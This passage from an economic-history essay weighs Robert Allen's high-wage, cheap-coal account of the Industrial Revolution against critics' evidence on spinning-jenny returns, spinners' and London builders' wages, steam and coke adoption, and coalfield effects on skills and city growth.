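Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the jenny remained much more profitable in England even on his critics' assumptions. He also argued that a spinner had little spare time to produce more yarn. Before she could spin a pound of cotton, someone had to clean it, card it (comb the fibres loose) and draw it into a soft, thick strand called a roving. Afterwards, someone had to wind the yarn into hanks. Allen estimates that these tasks took 1.067 days per pound, and the jenny did not shorten them. Other women in the village were busy too, so help was hard to find.

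At the wheel, 100 pounds of yarn took 100 days of spinning and about 107 days of other work, or 207 days in all. With a jenny, 300 pounds would take 100 days of spinning and 320 days of other work. The total of 420 days is more than one woman could work in a year, and what the critics count as the "same hours" is therefore about twice as many.

A fairer test keeps her total work at 207 days. Each pound then takes 1.4 days, so she can make about 148 pounds a year, and the same formula gives a return of about 63 per cent in England and 17 per cent in France. Allen's reply therefore still supports a large English advantage, but not his original conclusion that the jenny was plainly a bad investment in France, where a 17 per cent return made it borderline.

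The jenny's price may still have put French spinners off. It cost about a year and a half's earnings in France and little more than half a year's in England. Allen suggests that people of modest means would have wanted an exceptional return before committing so much money. If he is right, 15 per cent is too low a threshold for a poor household, and a Frenchwoman could sensibly have refused a machine that returned 17 per cent.

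Allen and his critics also assume that the jenny tripled productivity in both countries, which may be wrong. Lancashire spun mostly long-fibred cotton from the Americas, while France used a good deal of cotton from the eastern Mediterranean, which had short, brittle fibres. Louis-Casimir Brown, the inspector of manufactures for Picardy, reported in 1779 that the jenny was worth using only for very fine yarn, which could not be spun from short fibres. If the jenny only doubled productivity on French cotton, the table gives a return of −8.2 per cent for spinners who kept their output the same and 17.9 per cent for those who kept their hours the same, though the second figure ignores the extra time for preparation. French spinners may have had good reason to refuse the jenny largely because of their cotton, rather than because of wages or mechanics.

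### Did English spinners simply sell more?

Having argued that prices could not explain the difference, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese propose in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine* that it arose because English spinners had more customers. A jenny costs the same however much yarn its owner sells, so it pays only above a certain output. They put this minimum at about 32 pounds of yarn a year in England and 74 in France. They estimate that in 1766–67 the average English spinner produced 74 pounds of yarn and the average French spinner 24.

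On these figures, a jenny would just have been worth buying at French prices for a French spinner who sold as much as an English one, but not even at English prices for an English spinner who sold as little as a French one. Gragnolati and colleagues attribute the difference in sales to the home market. They calculate that in 1759, 51 per cent of the English had more than they needed for a respectable subsistence and so could afford cotton, compared with 22 per cent of the French in 1788.

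The argument has a serious weakness because nobody counted the spinners. To estimate pounds of cotton per spinner, Gragnolati and colleagues divide each country's cotton imports by its population and assume that 1 per cent of people in both countries spun cotton. France certainly used less cotton per head, but if a smaller share of its people spun it, each French spinner could have made as much yarn as an English one. They also assume that nobody could rent a jenny, although in their earlier paper they suggested renting as an obvious use for an idle one. If neighbours could share a jenny, whether it paid would not depend much on how much yarn a single spinner sold.

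### Why did nobody build one sooner?

The high English return makes it hard to explain why the jenny was not invented earlier. Crafts finds that at the English price the jenny would have returned 15 per cent with a wage of only 3.75 pence, 60 per cent of the wage that Allen used. According to Allen's own series for wages and capital costs, English labour had been expensive enough for that return since about 1650, and the jenny's design required no new science. With the longer hours that Crafts prefers, a wage of 2.51 pence would have been enough for the same return.

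Allen answered in 2015 that the relevant wage was the one women earned by spinning, which had a different history from men's wages. Using estimates by the historian Craig Muldrew, he finds that a full-time spinner earned about a third as much as a building labourer in the early seventeenth century and about two-thirds as much by 1750. The main cause was the wool industry, which needed the work of about 342,000 married women in 1640 and 786,000 in 1770, equivalent to 32 and 62 per cent of all women aged 25 to 59. Because spinners could move between fibres, the demand from wool raised pay in cotton too.

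With these wages, the return on a jenny is below 3 per cent at every date before 1700. It jumps to 20 per cent in 1700 and reaches about 33 per cent by the middle of the century. If the wage estimates are right, which other historians dispute, the unexplained delay shrinks from more than a century to about 65 years.

Earlier machines account for some of those 65 years. Lewis Paul patented his roller-spinning machine in 1738, so inventors were working on the problem within four decades, and the historian Eric Kerridge believes some people in Norwich were using spinning machines even earlier. This timing fits a rise in wages around 1700 much better than one around 1650.

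The result is as sensitive to hours of use as the comparison with France. Crafts's assumption of longer hours raises a return of 2.5 per cent to 18 per cent, so if the English return in the late seventeenth century was only just below 3 per cent, a busy spinner would have gained from a jenny then too. Spinners' wages also cannot explain why cotton spinning was mechanized first. Wool spinners earned much the same and were far more numerous, so a machine for wool would have had a bigger market. Inventors tried wool and linen early on but succeeded with cotton first, and the reason must lie in the fibres, the cotton trade or luck.

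Gragnolati and colleagues reach different dates by holding prices at their 1760s level and letting cotton imports per head vary. They find that the jenny would have paid in England from 1740 but in France only after 1790, by which time the French were turning to the mule. These dates match the history well. But they assume that every rise in imports meant more work for the same share of the population. A growing industry would also have recruited new spinners, and more spinners each making the same amount would not have made a jenny more profitable to its owner.

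### Arkwright's mill

Arkwright's water frame is a useful check because its buyer was a businessman who ran a mill full of machines all year. Doubts about part-time use, which affect every calculation of the jenny's profitability, therefore hardly apply.

Allen estimates that an Arkwright mill in England would have returned less than 3 per cent in the seventeenth century and 20 per cent by the middle of the eighteenth. The mill passed the 15 per cent threshold by a much smaller margin than the jenny did, and Arkwright took out his patent soon afterwards, in 1769. The mill is a better example than the jenny of Allen's general claim that the great inventions barely covered their costs at first. The timing still depends on the same estimates of women's wages.

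In his book Allen also concludes that the mill was worth building at British prices but not at French ones. America is harder for him to explain, because Crafts calculates that a mill in Philadelphia could have returned 32.5 per cent, well above the threshold. However, Crafts had no price for an American mill, so he adjusted Allen's English figures using wages and the cost of jennies in the two countries. A jenny was mostly carpentry, while a mill needed accurate metal rollers and gearing, so the price of an American jenny is a poor guide to what a working mill would have cost a Philadelphia merchant, or whether he could have found anyone to build it.

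## Were British workers really expensive?

All of Allen's rates of return depend on the cost of a day's labour, and historians have challenged most of the wages he used. Allen points out that wages affect both how well workers live and how much an employer saves by replacing labour with a machine. Much of the dispute concerns living standards, but only the employer's saving bears directly on why industrialization began in Britain.

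### How Allen compared wages

Comparisons between countries rely mainly on building labourers, because churches, hospitals and city governments hired builders for centuries and kept their accounts. Allen turns a labourer's daily wage into a standard of living with the formula

*welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250) ÷ (4 × yearly cost of one person's basket).*

He assumes 250 working days a year and a family of four. The basket is a fixed list of goods. At first he filled it with bread, beef and beer, but few workers outside north-western Europe could have afforded these. His wider comparisons therefore use a "bare bones" basket, which now supplies 2,100 calories a day, mostly from the cheapest local grain. A ratio of 1 means a labourer could just keep his family on that diet.

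In the 1790s Eden recorded the budget of a gardener in Ealing, near London, who earned £37 12s a year. The gardener complained of high prices, but his family ate white bread, meat and cheese and drank beer. Allen calculates that they could have saved nearly £18 a year by getting the same calories from oatmeal, and that the gardener earned about four times the cost of subsistence.

| Building labourers, 1700–60 | Welfare ratio |
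|---|---|
| London | 3 |
| Rest of southern England | 2 |
| Northern England | 1.5 |
| Northern Italy | 1 |

Labourers in Amsterdam also earned high real wages, while those in Vienna, Beijing and Delhi were about as poor as the Italians.

London had the highest wages in the table, but the jenny and the water frame were invented elsewhere. The historian Paolo Malanima compared Italian cities with southern English towns instead of London and found that Britain overtook Italy much later than Allen had thought. Allen calls this special pleading, since the Italian cities had once been among Europe's greatest. His objection may be fair when the subject is Italy's decline, but wages in southern towns seem more useful than London wages for explaining why the machines were invented, and wages in northern England would be more useful still.

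The welfare ratio also depends on which foods are in the subsistence basket, a choice that does not affect what an employer paid for a day's labour. Spain was too dry to grow oats, so López Losa and Piquero Zarauz recalculated the baskets for London and Madrid with wheat bread in both, and London's advantage shrank sharply. Allen replies that a poor Londoner could have lived on oats, so a basket of wheat bread does not measure subsistence in England.

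The number of days a man worked affects estimates of his annual earnings, but not of what a day of his labour cost. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that historians have underestimated the length of the working year during the Industrial Revolution. In *Looking for work?*, Judy Stephenson finds that builders on large London sites in the early 1700s worked far fewer days than historians had assumed.

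One correction does affect the comparison between labour and capital, which Allen makes using wages from Strasbourg. The economist Vincent Geloso noticed that the wages recorded for unskilled workers there between 1702 and 1764 were low compared with those in similar towns. The workers may also have received food on top of their wages. Allen accepts the point but finds that it makes little difference, because builders put up the mills and made the machines, so higher wages in Strasbourg would have made capital more expensive too.

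### Did British workers simply produce more?

In *Precocious Albion* (2014), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda accept that British wages were higher than French ones. They argue that British workers were better fed and more skilled, and so did more work for the money. If output per worker was higher by the same proportion as wages, labour cost no more per unit of output in Britain than in France.

Allen uses the heights of soldiers to show that British children ate well. French recruits averaged less than 164 centimetres in the 1780s and 1790s, while estimates for British working-class men range from 165 to 172 centimetres. Allen also writes that British adults were "physically strong" and had useful skills. A larger, better-fed man could probably dig or haul more in a day, though strength mattered less at a spinning wheel.

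Suppose a British worker earns 8 pence a day and makes 4 pieces of some product by hand, while a French worker earns 6 pence and makes 3. Each piece costs 2 pence in wages in both countries. The table shows how much two kinds of machine would save, not counting the cost of the machine.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | 8 pence | 6 pence |
| Pieces made by hand in a day | 4 | 3 |
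| Wage cost of each piece | 2 pence | 2 pence |
| Daily saving if a machine triples the worker's own speed | 16 pence | 12 pence |
| Daily saving if a machine makes 9 pieces whoever minds it | 10 pence | 12 pence |

With the first machine, the British worker makes 12 pieces for a wage of 8 pence. Making them by hand would have cost 24 pence, so the machine saves 16. The French worker makes 9 pieces for a wage of 6 pence. These would have cost 18 pence by hand, so the machine saves 12. If the machine costs 14 pence a day to own, it is profitable in Britain but not in France, even though unit labour cost is the same in both. Equal unit labour costs therefore do not always remove the extra incentive to mechanize, because a faster worker produces more with the same machine.

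The French employer saves more with the second machine because he pays less for someone to tend it. If a British worker could tend a third more machines than a French worker, the saving per machine would be 12 pence in both countries, and the objection would hold exactly.

The jenny's output depended on the spinner, while the output of Arkwright's water frame depended less on its operator. The productivity argument is therefore weaker against the jenny, Allen's favourite example, than against the factory machines that replaced it. But where the argument fails, that should still support Kelly and colleagues' explanation. British employers would then have been buying machines because their workers were good, and they had to pay good workers well.

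The size of the productivity gap matters too. If the British worker in the example made 3.3 pieces a day instead of 4, each piece would cost 2.4 pence in wages, about a fifth more than in France. In *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, the economics blogger pseudoerasmus writes that higher unit labour costs in Britain are "far from proven", which seems fair. Even if unit labour costs were equal in the two countries, Allen could still point to cheaper British machines. The argument therefore weakens his claim about expensive labour but doesn't refute the factor-price account.

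### What did spinners earn?

Historians have looked for direct evidence of what employers paid spinners. The most thorough search is in Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019).

Allen took his wages for spinners from Muldrew, and Humphries and Schneider went back to Muldrew's sources. Several were pamphlets by people promoting one branch of the cloth trade, who had reason to boast of the wages it paid. For the early 1770s, Allen used the economic historian Charles Feinstein's estimate of 12 pence a day, which Humphries and Schneider later traced to what was probably a single remark by Arthur Young.

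The cash book of Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier who sent wool out to people's homes for spinning, lists payments to 69 named spinners over 32 weeks in 1758–59. One of them, Widow Watson, returned 63 pounds of yarn over those weeks, usually one pound at a time. Griggs's spinners averaged 3.4 pounds a week, and even the best quarter of them managed only about 4. At Allen's figure of a pound a day, a full six-day week would have produced 6 pounds.

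Where a source gave only the piece rate (the payment per pound of yarn), Humphries and Schneider multiplied it by an estimate of how much yarn a spinner produced in a day. Altogether they collected about 2,550 wages from the 1570s to the 1810s.

| Period | Allen: pence a day | Humphries and Schneider: pence a day | Number of wages in their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–09 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| 1730–39 | – | 2.0 | 751 |
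| 1750–59 | 8 | 3.7 | 703 |
| 1760–69 | – | 3.2 | 26 |
| 1770–79 | 12, then 8 | 4.5 | 60 |

Other things equal, the wages in account books were about a third lower than those reported by commentators such as Young and Eden. Humphries and Schneider conclude that spinning was badly paid even for women's work, and that wages did not boom before the spinning jenny.

They also explain how demand for yarn could grow without raising wages much. A clothier who needed more yarn could send his wool further into the countryside, where many women and children had little other work. Griggs had about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. Workhouses and charity schools supplied cheap yarn, and the yarn makers of Suffolk met once a year to agree on what they would pay.

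Allen replied in 2018 that these figures confirmed his model. His 8 pence was the wage for a full day. He usually allows for part-time work by taking 40 per cent of the full-day wage, which gives 3.2 pence, close to the averages that Humphries and Schneider found. They did not know how many hours their spinners worked, and he thinks this explains why the wages they found for the 1750s range from 0.2 to 16 pence a day. He adds that spinning schools taught people who could not yet spin, and charities selected women who could not support themselves, so neither is evidence of what an ordinary spinner could do.

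Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* (2020) with 1,726 new observations, which gave much the same result. They accept that some women spun part-time. But they doubt that poor women stopped spinning every day when they could have earned more, and suggest that many worked long hours when they had wool and did other jobs when they did not. They also defend using workhouse records, arguing that clothiers bought yarn from workhouses and that the inmates were part of the industry.

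The most useful part of the exchange concerns cotton. In his 1823 history of the cotton trade, Richard Guest put the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. Allen divides this by the 8.3 pence a day that female servants earned and concludes that spinning a pound took 1.09 days. Humphries and Schneider noticed that Guest also gives the time. A weaver used 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days and needed three adults to prepare and spin it. If half of their work was spinning, 12 pounds took 21 days of labor, or 1.75 days a pound.

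At 9 pence a pound, this implies earnings of about 5 pence a day, well below Allen's 8 pence but above most of the averages in the table and not far from the 6.25 pence he used for the jenny. Guest was writing some sixty years later and did not give a source. But Thomas Jefferson's records imply that enslaved women in Virginia also spun about half a pound of cotton a day, even under compulsion. Allen's other new source, an American government survey of 1899, supports his pound a day, but Humphries and Schneider reasonably doubt that its compilers could still find anyone who had spun cotton by hand for a living.

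The jenny's profitability in England depends on a woman's yearly income from spinning, so the dispute over hours matters less than it might seem. Two-fifths of a day's work at 8 pence a day earns the same as a whole day's work at 3.2 pence, and over 250 days a year either would give a return of over 50 per cent by Allen's method. The number of days she spun matters more, because if she earned 3.2 pence on only 100 days a year, the return would fall to about 9 per cent, below his threshold of 15 per cent.

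Allen's claim about timing has less support. His 2018 reply left out the figure of 12 pence for the early 1770s. Without it, as Humphries and Schneider observe, his series is flat from 1750 to 1779, so it does not explain why three spinning inventions appeared close together in those years. They also examined 2,187 piece rates, which avoid the problem of hours because a clothier paid the same for a pound of yarn however long it took to spin. After allowing for differences in fibre, worker and source, they found no significant trend over time and no peak around 1760.

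The earlier rise in wages, around 1700, is harder to judge. Allen's series jumps from 3.8 pence in 1687 to 6 pence in 1700, but has only six figures for 1588 to 1750. Humphries and Schneider's first paper has only 14 wages for 1700–29, which also average about 6 pence. Their average then falls by two-thirds in the 1730s, but this may reflect a change in sources rather than a fall in spinners' pay. The earlier wages come from a few scattered reports, while nearly all those for the 1730s come from East Anglia, most of them from one workhouse in Ely. Pay may have risen around 1700, as Allen says, but the evidence is too thin to support an explanation of when an invention was made.

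These wages also don't show what cotton merchants were paying in Lancashire. The first sample has one wage from north-west England for the 1760s and ten for the 1770s, which average 5.9 pence. pseudoerasmus argues that a local shortage of cotton spinners could have encouraged mechanization even if spinners were cheap elsewhere. Humphries and Schneider accept that some regions had trouble getting cotton yarn at times. A local shortage would be a narrower and perhaps better explanation than a high-wage economy.

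Humphries and Schneider argue that inventors wanted the jenny to make children more productive and yarn more consistent. It forced adults to stoop, and a contemporary reported that children aged nine to twelve worked it with ease. Allen correctly objects that cheap female labour reduces the incentive to save it. But a machine that let a child do a woman's work would also have saved the difference in their pay, which Allen's calculation leaves out.

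English spinners were poorly paid but may still have earned more than French spinners. Allen took the wages for both countries from Young, and if Young exaggerated equally in both, the gap between the countries remains. Humphries and Schneider call for a study of what continental spinners actually received. French piece rates would be especially useful because they would directly measure the unit labour cost of spinning.

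### What did London's builders earn?

Since the 1930s, historians had taken London builders' wages from the accounts of institutions such as Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, showed that these figures were what building contractors charged their clients, and that the workers were paid less.

In December 1700, for example, the mason Edward Strong billed Greenwich Hospital for 20 days' work by William Loggans at 30 pence a day and 20 days by Edward James at 20 pence. He and Thomas Strong did about £55,000 of work at Greenwich between 1696 and 1708, and their rates had to cover foremen, transport, premises and other costs as well as the men's pay. Clients at Greenwich and Westminster typically paid 15 to 30 months late, which Stephenson estimates cost a contractor at least 10 per cent of his bill. Greenwich also deducted an average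 of 15 per cent from Strong's bills for day work.

Stephenson concludes that London builders earned 20 to 30 per cent less than historians had thought. This would put their wages below Amsterdam's and, until 1780, little above those in the rest of north-western Europe. *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets* (Stephenson 2017) cites the wage book of the contractor who built the south-west tower of St Paul's Cathedral, which records payments well below the rates billed to clients. *The pay of labourers and unskilled men on London building sites* (Stephenson 2016) adds that most of the "labourers" in the bills were semi-skilled and that many other men earned far less.

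Allen accepts a smaller correction at most. He finds that the craftsmen in Stephenson's evidence fall into two groups. The better-paid group, whom he identifies as masters, earned exactly what his series shows, and the others earned 15 per cent less. Averaging the two would reduce his figure for craftsmen by 8 per cent, and similar reasoning would reduce his figure for labourers by 17 per cent. He adds that most builders worked for piece rates, which encouraged them to work faster, so they may have earned more than these corrected day wages, or even more than his original ones.

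The argument about piece rates supports Allen's case on living standards but not on unit labour cost, because a man who earned more by laying more bricks cost no more per brick. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, also replies that piece rates cannot support the high-wage thesis, and finds, after taking new evidence into account, that English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe.

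London still leads poorer places after either correction. A cut of 17 per cent lowers its welfare ratio from 3 to 2.5, and a cut of 30 per cent lowers it to 2.1, still about twice the level of northern Italy. pseudoerasmus makes a similar comparison with Paris. In Allen's figures, real wages there were about 50 per cent of London's in 1750–75 and 57 per cent in 1775–86. Stephenson's correction raises these to about 62 and 71 per cent, so Londoners still earned 40 to 60 per cent more than Parisians. However, London probably no longer ranks at the top of north-western Europe after correction.

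These comparisons assume that the continental wages are right. Allen objects that Stephenson raises them too readily, for instance by applying Geloso's point about eighteenth-century Strasbourg to three centuries. But if the continental figures are what workers received and the London figures are what contractors charged, the original comparison overstated London wages relative to continental ones.

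Stephenson's discovery weakens claims about how well Londoners lived more than claims about what their labour cost, because the contractors' rates are still some guide to what employers paid. Greenwich Hospital paid 20 pence for a day of Edward James's work, however much of it James received. A mill owner who hired men directly would have paid them less than a contractor charged, but he would have had to supervise them himself.

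### Cheap mechanics

Skilled artisans, unlike ordinary labourers, appear to have been cheaper in Britain than in France, at least relative to other workers, but the evidence is not strong. Much of what historians know about the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers comes from the same builders' series, and Stephenson warns that its errors also affect arguments about that gap. In Strong's bill, a mason cost 50 per cent more than a labourer. Applying Allen's corrections to those rates widens the gap to 66 per cent.

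If mechanics were cheap relative to other workers, that would help Allen's argument, because mechanics made the machines. Suppose a machine takes 100 days of a mechanic's time, and mechanics earn 12 pence a day in both countries. If spinners earn 8 pence a day in Britain and 6 in France, the machine costs 150 days of a spinner's wages in Britain and 200 in France. The machine is therefore a better investment in Britain, and would be better still if British mechanics earned less than French ones.

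Kelly and colleagues can use the same fact, that British mechanics were cheap, as a sign that they were plentiful. Low demand could also have made them cheap, but this is unlikely because British makers of watches, instruments and tools were all competing for skilled men. Mechanics were probably cheap because Britain had trained so many. In that case, the supply of skilled workers was one reason British machines were cheap.

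## Did cheap coal matter as power, as heat or as a school for skill?

Allen's account depends on both high wages and cheap coal. Historians argue about what British workers earned, but few doubt that fuel was very cheap on the English coalfields. They disagree about what it did for industry. Coal could drive engines and heat furnaces, and Kelly and colleagues add that the trades that burned it for heat trained the mechanics who later built the machines.

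### How much fuel a day's wage could buy

Allen compares fuels by their heat content in British thermal units (BTU). A million BTU is roughly the heat in 80 pounds of coal. Our World in Data's *Wages relative to the price of energy* (2018) gives his measure as

*building labourer's wage ÷ price of 1 million BTU.*

Where wages are high relative to energy prices, an employer has more to gain from a machine that burns fuel to save labour. In the early 1700s energy was cheapest in Newcastle and most expensive in Beijing, with Paris close to Beijing and London and Amsterdam in the middle. The ratio of wages to energy prices was very high in Newcastle, which Allen attributes more to cheap coal than to high wages.

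Very cheap energy was an advantage of the British coalfields rather than of Britain as a whole. Shipping coal from Newcastle to Amsterdam cost about as much as shipping it to London, so coal sold for nearly the same price in both cities. Wages were also high in both, so their ratios of wages to energy prices cannot have been far apart.

Cheap fuel could also make up for expensive labour. In the late eighteenth century British glassmakers brought the French method of making plate glass to Ravenshead in Lancashire. Delaunay Deslandes, who ran the French works at Saint-Gobain, expected them to fail because English workers lived on meat and beer and spent three times as much as his own workers did. But English coal cut the fuel bill to a sixth of the French one, which allowed the business to pay high wages and still compete, even though coal did not replace any workers.

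### Why the first engines stayed at the mines

Newcomen's engine wasted most of its heat. As *The Triumvirate* (2021) explains, the steam had to reheat the cylinder after every squirt of cold water. Allen gives a figure of 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for 1727. At that rate, a 10-horsepower engine running continuously would have burned nearly 5 tons a day. Coal mines had waste coal to burn, but anyone else had to pay for coal and its transport.

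Britain had most of the coal mines and therefore most of the engines. Belgium, which had the largest coal industry on the Continent, had the second most engines, followed by France. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, The Roots of Progress' review of Allen's book, quotes passages in which he denies that foreigners were ignorant of the engine. He says it was famous, and that they could buy the parts and hire English mechanics to install it.

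Better fuel economy let engines spread because

*fuel cost per horsepower-hour = coal burned per horsepower-hour × price of coal.*

Suppose coal costs 5 shillings a ton at the mine and 20 shillings in a distant town. An engine that burns 44 pounds per horsepower-hour uses 1.2 pence of coal in that time at the mine and 4.7 pence in the town. An engine that burns 3 pounds, the best figure for 1847, uses 0.1 pence at the mine and 0.3 pence in the town. The later engine costs less to fuel in the town than the early one did at the mine, and would until coal in the town cost nearly 15 times as much as at the mine.

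France and Germany had very little steam power around 1800. They began to install much more in the second third of the nineteenth century, after engineers had adapted compounding to engines that turned machinery. A compound engine uses the same steam in two cylinders in turn. Shipping followed a similar pattern. A steamship has to carry its own coal, so steam replaced sail on short routes first. Steamers had taken over the trade between Britain and the nearest Continental ports by 1855, and cargo voyages to the eastern Mediterranean by 1865. They took over the route to Asia only in the 1880s.

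British engineers had good reason to save coal even though much of Britain had plenty of it. Cornwall had tin and copper mines to drain but no coalfield, so its mine owners had to ship in coal. In Allen's figures, the pumping engines that used the least coal per unit of work are Cornish.

### Coke instead of charcoal

Coke smelting is a strong case for the importance of prices, but it has little to do with wages. Changing from charcoal to coke replaces one fuel with another, so the choice depends on the price of coal relative to charcoal. Coal cost three-quarters more in France than in England, while charcoal cost less than half as much, so the relative price of coal was at least three and a half times as high in France as in England. Nearly all British ironmakers had changed to coke by 1800, while those in other countries hardly began to do so until the middle of the nineteenth century.

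The ironworks at Le Creusot, in Burgundy, was close to an experiment in using British skill without British prices. Its advisers, the Wilkinson brothers, had built coke furnaces in Staffordshire. The works failed at first, but new owners made it succeed in the 1830s, when charcoal was more expensive and furnaces were more efficient. The Roots of Progress describes this as very strong evidence for Allen's factor-price explanation.

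This is good evidence, but it does not entirely rule out a lack of skill as an explanation. Coal varies greatly in its chemistry and ash content, and Kelly and colleagues argue that furnace workers learned over generations how to handle their local coal. Someone who knew Staffordshire coal might not have known how to smelt with Burgundian coal, and the later success could partly reflect fifty years of learning. Still, charcoal was so cheap in France that even a well-run coke furnace would probably have struggled to compete in the 1780s.

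Coal became more important to ironmaking as output grew. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* puts British iron production at 28,000 tonnes a year in the 1750s, 180,000 in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850. It also cites the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimate that woodland covering half of Britain could have supplied charcoal for at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. At that rate, charcoal for the output of 1800 would have required about 7 per cent of the country's land, and charcoal for the output of 1850 would have required all of it. Britain could therefore have made its iron without coal in 1800, at a higher cost, but not in 1850.

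### How much power came from coal?

Coal supplied little of the power in early factories. Kelly and colleagues cite estimates that water supplied about 70 per cent of British industrial power in 1800 and coal about 20 per cent. Crafts's figures, reproduced in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014), show that steam took over much later.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Total horsepower | Steam's share |
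|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 170,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 350,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 2,300,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 9,842,000 | 98% |

In 1800, steam engines powered the spinning of at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton, and weavers worked almost entirely by hand until the 1820s. Spinning needed little power, and a waterwheel cost about a quarter as much per horsepower to install as a steam engine. Waterwheels needed no fuel, and their owners paid no royalties to Watt's firm. New iron wheels lasted for decades, while engines lasted only for years. Early engines also ran too unevenly for spinning. Mill owners turned to steam in the early nineteenth century, as engines improved and good river sites became scarce. New Lanark, the most famous British cotton mill, still ran on water when it closed in 1968.

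Coal was also a small part of most manufacturers' costs. Mokyr calculated in 1983 that Irish businesses had paid 100 to 150 per cent more for coal than British ones, but that outside metalworking fuel was at most 4 per cent of their costs. Lower Irish wages should have more than offset the difference. The economic historians Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated what it would have cost Britain to replace all its coal with timber from the Baltic. They put the cost at no more than 4 per cent of national income even in the 1860s, although they accept that Baltic timber would have been running short by then.

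An industry that spent little on coal may still have depended on it. Between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned 10 pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, and the bill was small because coal was cheap. But the sceptics seem right about the late eighteenth century. Arkwright's and Crompton's machines did not need cheap coal to be profitable, because water could drive them.

### Coal as heat

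Coal was already England's main fuel by the time mills began to use it for power. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Energy Transitions in History*, coal's share of the energy used in England and Wales rose from 10 per cent in 1560 to 35 per cent in 1660 and 64 per cent in 1760. Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, so the rise to 35 per cent happened without steam power. People burned coal to heat their homes and to make bricks, glass, soap, lime and beer.

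Prices drove the switch from wood to coal. At the end of the Middle Ages, heat from wood cost about as much as heat from coal, and most people preferred wood because the sulphur in coal smelled foul and spoiled many products. As London grew, its suppliers had to bring wood from further away. By 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat, and people redesigned their equipment to burn coal. This is a fairly clear case of innovation induced by an expensive input, in this case wood, almost two centuries before the spinning jenny.

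Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* points out that almost every city associated with the Industrial Revolution stood on or near coal that people could dig from shallow pits. Coal may also have changed where people lived before steam power spread. In *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026) follow the population of English counties from 1086 to 1750. To separate coal's effect from other causes of growth, they use the Dissolution of the Monasteries, Henry VIII's seizure of church property, which changed who could profit from the coal beneath it. They estimate that switching from wood to coal had raised population density in the affected counties by about 28 per cent by 1750.

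### How heat could train mechanics

Kelly and colleagues argue that cheap heat mattered most because it let Britain build up a wide range of metal trades over several centuries. Brassmakers were the first to use the reverberatory furnace, the kind Cort used for puddling, followed by makers of glass and pottery and, in the 1740s, steelmakers. Cort was therefore adapting a technique that furnace workers had practised since at least the sixteenth century. Even so, the Welsh ironmaster Richard Crawshay experimented for years before he could make iron that customers wanted at a price they would pay.

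Much early industry grew up between Liverpool, Birmingham and Sheffield, which had been centres of metalworking since the sixteenth century. Fuel helped determine where each trade settled. Lancashire's watchmakers worked near a seam of low-sulphur coal that suited brass, while Birmingham and Sheffield had coal, iron ore and fire clay close together.

Mining also taught people technical skills. Miners had to find seams, ventilate tunnels, lift coal and move it overland, and they were the first to use iron rails. George Stephenson, Richard Trevithick and the other leading steam engineers after Watt all began in mining.

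Kelly and colleagues test the link between coal and skill across the 41 English counties. They measure skill by the share of men in their sixties in 1851 who were mechanics or toolmakers, counting each man in the county where he was born. Most of these mechanics and toolmakers had trained in the 1790s. In their estimates, a county twice as far from coal produced about a fifth to a quarter fewer of them. This supports their argument, but the men trained after the first cotton mills had opened, so the figures cannot show that coal had produced the skill before then.

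London is an exception. It became a centre of watch and instrument making without a coalfield, because ships brought in coal and a large, wealthy population bought the products. A town could therefore acquire skilled metalworkers without having the cheapest fuel.

### Did mechanics matter to the metal industry?

Kelly and colleagues' results do not support the idea that the metal industry grew fastest where mechanics were most common, though the same logic might suggest it. The table gives their estimates for employment in 1851, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

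| Type of work | Distance from coal | Mechanical skill | Traditional metal county |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | −0.21 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.14) | 1.21 (0.18) |
| Metal manufacturing | −0.60 (0.23) | 0.15 (0.35) | 1.89 (0.43) |
| Metal products | −0.15 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 1.09 (0.16) |
| Sheet metal | −0.10 (0.16) | 0.12 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.30) |

Doubling the distance from coal reduces employment in metal manufacturing by about a third. Kelly and colleagues call coal a strong predictor of all three types of work, but the estimates for the other two, metal products and sheet metal, are too imprecise to support this. Mechanical skill does not help predict employment in any of the three.

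The strongest predictor of metal employment is location in Staffordshire, Warwickshire or Worcestershire, the old metalworking centres of the West Midlands. With the other factors held constant, these counties had more than three times as much metal employment as others. Kelly and colleagues explain that smelting and forging in 1851 still relied on traditional skills, which a count of mechanics and toolmakers misses. Their explanation is plausible, but good local coal or ore could produce the same result. The same counties also often had both coal and mechanics, and 41 counties are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

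### Coalfields and the growth of cities

In the largest study of coal and location, Fernihough and O'Rourke compared the populations of 2,147 cities across Europe between 1300 and 1900 with their distance from the nearest of 124 coalfields. If the new technology made coal valuable, cities near coalfields should have started to grow faster than others only after it arrived. They control for lasting differences between cities, changes within each country, and features such as coasts, rivers and soil.

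Mining companies may have opened coalfields because a growing city was nearby. To deal with this, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used each city's distance from Carboniferous rock, which formed in the age that produced most of Europe's coal. The location of this rock does not depend on where cities grew.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke found that proximity to coal made little difference to city size before the Industrial Revolution and a large difference afterwards. When they excluded British cities, the effect was weaker and appeared later, as one would expect if the technology spread from Britain. In the published version (2021), they again found no relationship before 1750 and much faster growth near coalfields after it. The lack of an early effect on cities does not necessarily contradict the earlier rise in English population, since coal could raise the rural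 population without creating large cities.

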